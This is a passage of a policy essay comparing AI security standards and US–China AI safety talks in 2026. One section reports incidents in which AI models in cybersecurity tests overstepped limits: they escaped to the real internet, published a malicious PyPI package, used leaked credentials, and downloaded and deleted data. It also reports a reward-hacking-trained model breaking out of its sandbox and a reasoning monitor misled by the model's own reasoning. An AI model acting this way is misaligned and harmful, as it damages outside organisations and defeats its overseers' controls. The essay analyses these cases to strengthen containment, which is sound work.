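On monitoring, an operator "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse the logs. A hospital could therefore meet the requirement without ever reading its logs. If someone had poisoned its triage model and the model began to miss cases of sepsis, the evidence in the logs could go unnoticed for months.

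Many of the "shall" clauses leave open how much a company must do. For model weights and training data that could be confidential, ETSI requires that "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place". It doesn't define "proportionate" or specify which attackers the protections must stop. Other clauses add specific measures, such as restricted access, separate development environments, and limits on how fast outsiders can query a model. But a developer with a password on a shared server and one with isolated, guarded machines could both call their protection proportionate.

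Another clause requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, taking account of "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Suppose a hospital estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of a poisoning attack on its AI system that would cost it €1 million, an expected loss of €20,000 a year. If the best defence costs €30,000 a year, the hospital can choose something cheaper and still meet the clause. A more cautious hospital with the same figures could buy the more expensive defence. An auditor can check whether each hospital did the analysis and followed its own policy, but not whether the policy was reasonable.

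This is a common way to run a business, and no committee could work out what every control would cost every hospital. But it means that counting verbs makes the standard look more demanding than it is. Developers must test their models before release, but ETSI sets no result that a model must achieve. They must also ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI doesn't specify which attacks or how often systems must withstand them.

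The count also measures only what companies agree to do on paper. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, separates this from depth in practice, which researchers have to estimate from how members behave. EN 304 223 is too new for anyone to have made that estimate. A large buyer could get suppliers to take even the standard's vaguest clauses seriously by refusing to deal with careless ones.

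### Guidance for every kind of organisation

ISO/IEC 27090 contains no requirements. Its scope, as stated in ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), covers companies, governments and charities of any size that develop or use AI.

The threats it covers include data poisoning, model theft, prompt injection, inputs crafted to mislead a model, and ways of working out what was in a model's training data. According to ISO27001security, the text describes each attack and its possible consequences, and advises on how to detect and counter it. Each threat gets only about a page, so there can't be much detail on any one defence. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to an attacker's possible targets. Another covers AI versions of conventional attacks, and a third covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together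 without pooling their data. A long list of references points to research and more practical advice.

This is useful to a developer who has never heard of data poisoning. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its supplier has done enough, because a supplier can read the page on poisoning and change nothing without breaking any rule.

According to ISO27001security, the standard also concentrates on motivated and capable adversaries and largely disregards insiders in the organisations that develop or use AI. An engineer who copies a model before joining a competitor may be the most likely thief, and doesn't need to get past the company's outer defences. The drafters may have given insiders little attention because general security standards already cover them.

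The committee dropped "failures" from the scope late in the process. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), the draft that the national bodies voted on, still covered them. The change may simply have made the text more precise, and nothing public shows which country wanted it.

### Two stricter designs

The EU's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is more ambitious than the two finished standards. Neither of them contains anything like the "objective criteria" that CEN/CENELEC promises in *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

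The contents list shows how the drafters plan to provide them. For each main kind of attack, and for flaws in the model, the draft covers how to prevent the problem, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and limit the damage. Another chapter covers testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning and what a tester should assume the attacker knows.

Those assumptions can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a tester makes small changes to 100 patient records to see whether the triage model will wrongly rank the patients as not urgent. A tester who can only send in records and read the scores might succeed with five. One who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes are most likely to cause an error, and might succeed with 60. A developer free to choose would prefer the tester with less access.

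It is uncertain how much of the promise will be kept. The clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with parts of four others, so it can hardly contain detailed pass marks for every attack. It more likely tells providers how to set their own. CEN/CENELEC also recognise that techniques are more mature for some systems than for others. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use something else and justify the choice in its technical documentation. ETSI's supply chain clause allows a similar exception, but here regulators can ask to see the justification, because the AI Act gives them power over providers of high-risk systems.

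The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Its definition of a confidentiality attack covers extracting secrets by studying a system's outputs or using its interfaces, so breaking into a server and copying the model's weights would mostly fall under ordinary security standards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, addresses that problem by defining five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. A developer reaches a level if its defences would probably defeat an operation by those attackers.

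| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable institutions, mainly state agencies, in standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
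| 5 | The same institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The levels make "proportionate" specific. A company whose model ranks patients in one hospital might reasonably aim for level 2. A company whose model could help terrorists build weapons should aim much higher, though the RAND researchers doubted that anyone could yet reach level 5. A customer who hears that a developer's protections are at level 3, rather than just "proportionate", knows that they should stop a dishonest employee but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service.

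RAND's researchers had an easier task than a standards committee because they wrote for the few companies with the most capable models and didn't need 42 countries to approve the result. An auditor would also find it hard to confirm that a developer has reached a given level, because nobody can hire 100 expert hackers for a year to test each one. But grading defences by the attackers they can stop doesn't require a small membership, and it is the kind of flexibility that removes the conflict between breadth and depth in Gilligan's model.

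| Document | Who approved it | Whom it is for | What decides how strong a defence must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | European national bodies | Any organisation, except for pure research | The company's analysis, costs and risk tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC members, with the US and China entitled to vote | Organisations of every type and size | The organisation |
| prEN 18282 | Nobody yet; European national bodies will decide | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Criteria in the text, with justified alternatives |
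| RAND's levels | No vote | Developers of the most capable models | The attacker the developer wants to stop |

### Rivalry, immature methods or one text for all

Allies wrote and approved ETSI's EN 304 223, and its 25 references include documents from the United States, Europe, Australia and the G7 but none from China. Yet the standard does not specify how well a developer must protect its model weights or how many attacks a model must survive. This suggests that rivalry is not the main cause of imprecise standards. If it were, EN 304 223 should be much more precise than ISO/IEC 27090.

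The two standards differ in form, since 49 of ETSI's 72 provisions contain a requirement and the ISO/IEC text has none. Rivalry could have contributed to this difference, because a government that distrusts the others may find guidance easier to accept than requirements. But committees with rival members can still publish requirements. The United States and China are members of both SC 27, which also publishes ISO/IEC 27001, and the AI committee, SC 42, which published ISO/IEC 42001. Both of those standards contain requirements.

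This comparison shows that a text can be thin without rivals, but it doesn't rule out rivalry as one of the reasons ISO/IEC 27090 is thin. ETSI also wanted an audience beyond Europe. It announced its own standard as "globally relevant" and practical across diverse sectors, so its drafters may have avoided demands that foreign companies would reject.

Immature methods at first look like a strong explanation for why some provisions are less firm than others. ETSI is firm where ordinary software security has settled practices, and 19 of the 21 provisions on assets, infrastructure, supply chain and disposal are pure requirements. AI raises newer problems in human responsibility, testing and monitoring, where only four of the 15 provisions are pure requirements.

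The individual clauses fit this explanation less well. Even on a generous count, perhaps seven of the 23 pure recommendations depend on methods that researchers are still working out, such as making a model's outputs explainable, checking that nobody can reconstruct training data from them, and monitoring the model's internal states. The other 16 cover things that companies already know how to do. For example, developers "should" record the web address and date of the public data they collect and tell users which uses are prohibited, and companies "should" hire independent security testers.

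The more likely reason for these softer clauses is that the standard has to fit everybody. A bank can pay for independent testers, but two people adapting a free model for a local charity probably can't. ETSI notes that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. With a single text, the drafters could either burden the charity with a requirement or excuse the bank from it, by leaving it out or writing "should". They could have set different requirements for each if the standard had levels.

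Immature methods better explain why there are no pass marks. If a committee wanted developers to detect 95 per cent of poisoned records, it would need an agreed set of poisoned records for the test, and attackers would soon learn to make records unlike those in the set. A developer could pass and still miss the few records that mattered, as in the attack on sepsis patients who take a particular drug. Until researchers have better tests, a precise number might only create false confidence.

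A comparison within Europe supports the same conclusion. European national bodies decide on both EN 304 223 and the draft prEN 18282, but the draft has more detailed measures and tests. It is written for high-risk systems, so it has little need to suit organisations such as charities. It is also meant to help companies prove that they comply with a law, and the Commission sent back an earlier version. Either difference could explain the extra detail, which caused a long delay. A change of voters can't explain it, because much the same bodies vote on both texts.

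The need to suit every organisation therefore seems to explain most of the recommendations, and immature methods seem to explain most of the missing pass marks. Rivalry could still matter more in a text that tried to grade defences by the type of attacker they can stop. The attackers at RAND's top two levels are mainly state agencies, so the governments that run the most capable agencies would be voting on defences against their own operations.

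### Can a thin base be tightened?

Supporters of thin standards reasonably argue that a weak common text is a place to start. The AI Standards Hub, a British project, expects organisations to use EN 304 223 as a baseline in supplier contracts and to find it easier to produce evidence for audits. Once thousands of companies use the same terms and keep the same records, a later edition can set stricter requirements.

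Research on trade offers some support. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of countries start with shallow deals because their members want such different things. They expect the problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. It would be encouraging if this held for standards too, but trading partners can offer each other concessions on other goods, and a committee working on data poisoning has fewer concessions to offer.

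ISO/IEC 27001 is the obvious test of whether a thin standard becomes firmer over time, because it is old enough to show how its text changed. It began as British guidance in 1995. Three years later Britain added a second part with requirements, which became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. The text did become firmer fairly quickly, but the important step, from advice to requirements, happened within Britain, before any rival state had a vote.

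The later editions are less encouraging. Over 17 years the standard came to cover more subjects, but it still lets companies choose their own controls and has never specified how strong a control must be. ISO and IEC revised it in 2013 and 2022, cutting the list of controls in its annex from 133 to 114 and then to 93. They did this mostly by merging overlapping controls, so the shorter list doesn't mean a weaker standard. In 2022 they also added eleven new controls on subjects such as cloud services and threat intelligence.

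Governments can also tighten a standard from outside the committee. Britain published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer products in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a specification and then a European Standard, the same route that EN 304 223 later took. In 2024 Britain made three of the code's provisions compulsory, including a ban on default passwords that are the same on every device. The voluntary text made that law easier to write, but the rules became binding only when the government legislated, and it chose just a few of the clearest.

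ETSI is already adding to its AI standard. In June 2026 it released security requirements for the computing platforms on which companies train and run models (ETSI, 2026). It has also announced a report that will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Its January 2026 method for continuous assessment lets a company check its compliance repeatedly as a model changes, instead of waiting for an occasional audit (ETSI, 2026). This should reveal when a hospital stops following its own rules, but it won't make the rules stricter.

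The most direct attempt to firm up the standard is TS 104 216, a specification for evaluating AI systems against its provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The specification can't make the standard's recommendations mandatory, so a hospital would still be free to ignore its logs. But it could make the vague requirements much more definite, for example by having assessors accept protections as proportionate only when they would stop a named kind of attacker. If assessors only had to confirm that the developer had considered the matter and written down a decision, developers could be certified against a clause on weights that was still as weak as it is now.

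A weak common standard could limit how strict European countries can make their own standards, at least until the next revision. A country that wants stricter rules can still pass a law or write them into its own contracts. But because national standards may not conflict with EN 304 223, the country may no longer be able to publish those rules as a standard of its own.

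## Do security standards reach harms that no attacker causes?

Security standards only indirectly reach harms that no attacker causes. The measures that keep intruders out of a system can also contain a badly behaved model, so they prevent some harm even when nobody is attacking. But the finished AI security standards are meant mainly to protect a system's owner, and they leave open whether the owner should have trained or released the model at all. There is also little evidence that agreement on security leads rival states to agree on safety. In 2026 the United States and China took up safety directly, although they have put little of what they agreed in writing.

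### Whose losses count

ISO/IEC 27090, the AI security guidance, covers deliberate attacks that concern an AI system's owner. According to ISO27001security, it leaves out dangers to users and outsiders, such as a spammer learning new techniques from a chatbot, and largely disregards design flaws and bugs. It also excludes attacks by one AI system on another.

An owner who considers only its own losses will also spend too little on protecting others. Suppose a developer testing a model in a closed environment sees a 1 per cent chance each year that the model will get out and damage other companies' systems. The developer would lose €200,000, mostly in reputation, and the other companies would lose €2 million. Its own expected loss is €2,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend €10,000 a year on a better barrier. The expected loss to everyone is €22,000 a year, which would justify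 the expense. A court could correct this by making the developer pay for the damage. ETSI's standard doesn't, because it lets each company weigh costs against its own tolerance for risk.

### The Claude incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. It had disclosed three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nobody had attacked the models or meant them to attack a real target.

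All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to search.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for a way to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it used a free disposable address to open an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One system leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of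 the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Two ordinary security measures that apply here are network separation and least privilege. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs. It would have helped the victims, since leaked credentials are less useful to an intruder if they don't open a database.

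The third measure is logging. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had records of the tests but generally reviewed only a sample afterwards. One of the incidents, from January, was not discovered until August because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. A later search of 481 million records found no other cases as serious. ETSI only recommends reading the logs, so a company could meet the ETSI standard and still take seven months to notice a break-in by its own model.

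Anthropic has since asked outside testers to follow a set of practices that could almost serve as a first draft of a containment standard:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
- Before testing starts, the model tries to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that the task is possible, since a model that can't complete its task is more likely to look for a way round.
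- The prompt sets out the permitted targets and actions as instructions.
- A monitor ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes beyond them.

Most of this is familiar to security specialists, except that the likely intruder is the model itself. Rival states might well accept such a standard because it doesn't depend on either side's technology, and China's TC260 has also described models breaking out of tests into real systems. It would protect outsiders without requiring governments to agree on what a good model is.

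### What isolation leaves open

Some AI agents, such as those that book travel or buy supplies, need internet access to be useful, and strangers' safety then depends partly on how the model behaves. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic found that its models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls biased reasoning, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task, which it calls recklessness. To study the PyPI case, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

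In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. Even with a perfect measurement, somebody would have to decide whether 30 per cent, or 3 per cent, was low enough for release, and an auditor can't settle that by confirming that a test environment is sealed.

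Training raises a similar problem. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents, especially tasks that a model can complete by cheating. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of such tasks. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It behaved less badly before this training. A developer could follow all the advice in ISO/IEC 27090 on deliberate attacks and still train a model on such tasks, because the tasks are not attacks.

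A model's behaviour can also weaken the security around it. One of Anthropic's new monitors checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. In a test on the PyPI case, it missed the danger because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning. Other monitors would have blocked the attack, but a developer who relied on this one would have received no warning, despite having a log.

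### What governments said about safety in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese announcement uses the term "artificial intelligence".

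The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's "security risks" and always keep it under human control. Euronews' headline on the same talks, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), uses "safety" instead, but both words probably translate the Chinese *anquan*.

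The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Bessent counted this among the trip's major achievements. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

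Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027.

| Statement | Form | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Written, in separate announcements | What counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
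| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken, by Trump | What the guardrails are |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent | How it would work |
| AI always under human control | Written, in China's account of Xi's remarks | How either country would ensure it |
| Manchester Compact | Written, as a British proposal | An agreed text and signatories |

The Claude incidents show why the gaps in the incident channel matter. If one of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package had been in a Chinese hospital, the two announcements would not have settled whether Washington had to tell Beijing, or how soon. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also don't identify who would staff the channel. And a government can't pass on a warning about an incident that the developer hasn't noticed.

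### Does security open the way to safety?

Supporters of starting with security hope that rivals who cooperate on an easy subject will build enough trust and working contacts to take on a harder one. Bessent made a similar case for the AI dialogue in a November speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and thought they would need to cover new risks as the technology advanced. Before the September talks, the think tank Center for American Progress made a related argument in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It hoped that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could create room to keep AI under human control.

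Both arguments are for starting with talks about safety, though, so they are better arguments for small steps than for security standards. The order of events doesn't support the security argument either. The two governments announced their dialogue in September, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 in October. By then, Chinese and American experts had worked together on security standards for many years, including twenty years in which they argued about wireless networks.

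The dialogue has made slow progress. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States wanted to manage particular risks. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails again in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

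The September announcement was therefore a modest advance. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole but thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Trust between the two countries has not obviously grown. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

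Critics worry that easy agreements let governments claim progress without doing the harder work. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what happens next. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained more directly about security when Britain's renamed institute said it would not focus on bias.

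Britain is also delaying AI legislation. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. But those principles are about safety, and so was the unwritten military agreement that Bessent called an achievement. Governments can evidently take credit for vague agreements on either subject.

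The other worry is that security work takes up scarce experts' time. European Commission officials blame a shortage of technical expertise for delays to the AI Act standards, so an expert who spends two years on the cybersecurity draft may well be needed elsewhere. But safety work loses out only if that person would otherwise have done it, and a specialist in encryption might never have joined a group on fairness.

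Anthropic's experience is weak evidence against the worry. During 2026 it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Most new product features had to wait, so the moves mainly set back product work. A standards committee has no product engineers to reassign, however, and it may need the same scarce experts as a safety committee.

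### Three groups of states

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes dividing the work differently, by matching each kind of standard to a group of states. The first group is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, all broadly aligned with the United States. The second is the United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories. The third is the membership of SC 42, the AI committee. The paper rates each group for responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy and technical expertise.

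| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42 members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

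The US–China example has held up best. Two years later the two governments chose incidents as the subject of their first AI channel, though the treasury secretary led the talks and the safety institutes had no visible part in the announcement. A channel also falls far short of a response plan, which would have to specify who does what after an alert.

The high rating for allies fits the speed of ETSI's AI security standard but not the delays to the EU's risk management draft, though much the same countries vote on both. ETSI also left safety thresholds out of its standard, although allies were best placed to set them, according to the paper.

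Work on ISO/IEC 27090 has been slow, which supports the low rating for speed in the widest group. The low rating for expertise doesn't apply to security, because SC 27 has many specialists. SC 42 might benefit from the paper's proposal that safety institutes advise their national standards bodies, but most institutes would need more staff and a wider mandate to do so.

The Manchester Compact falls between these groups. The G20 includes the United States, China and every Seoul signatory except Singapore, but it has far fewer countries than SC 42. Diplomats could probably agree on principles there sooner than an ISO committee could finish a standard. Somebody would then have to turn "human oversight" into clauses that a developer could follow and an auditor could check.
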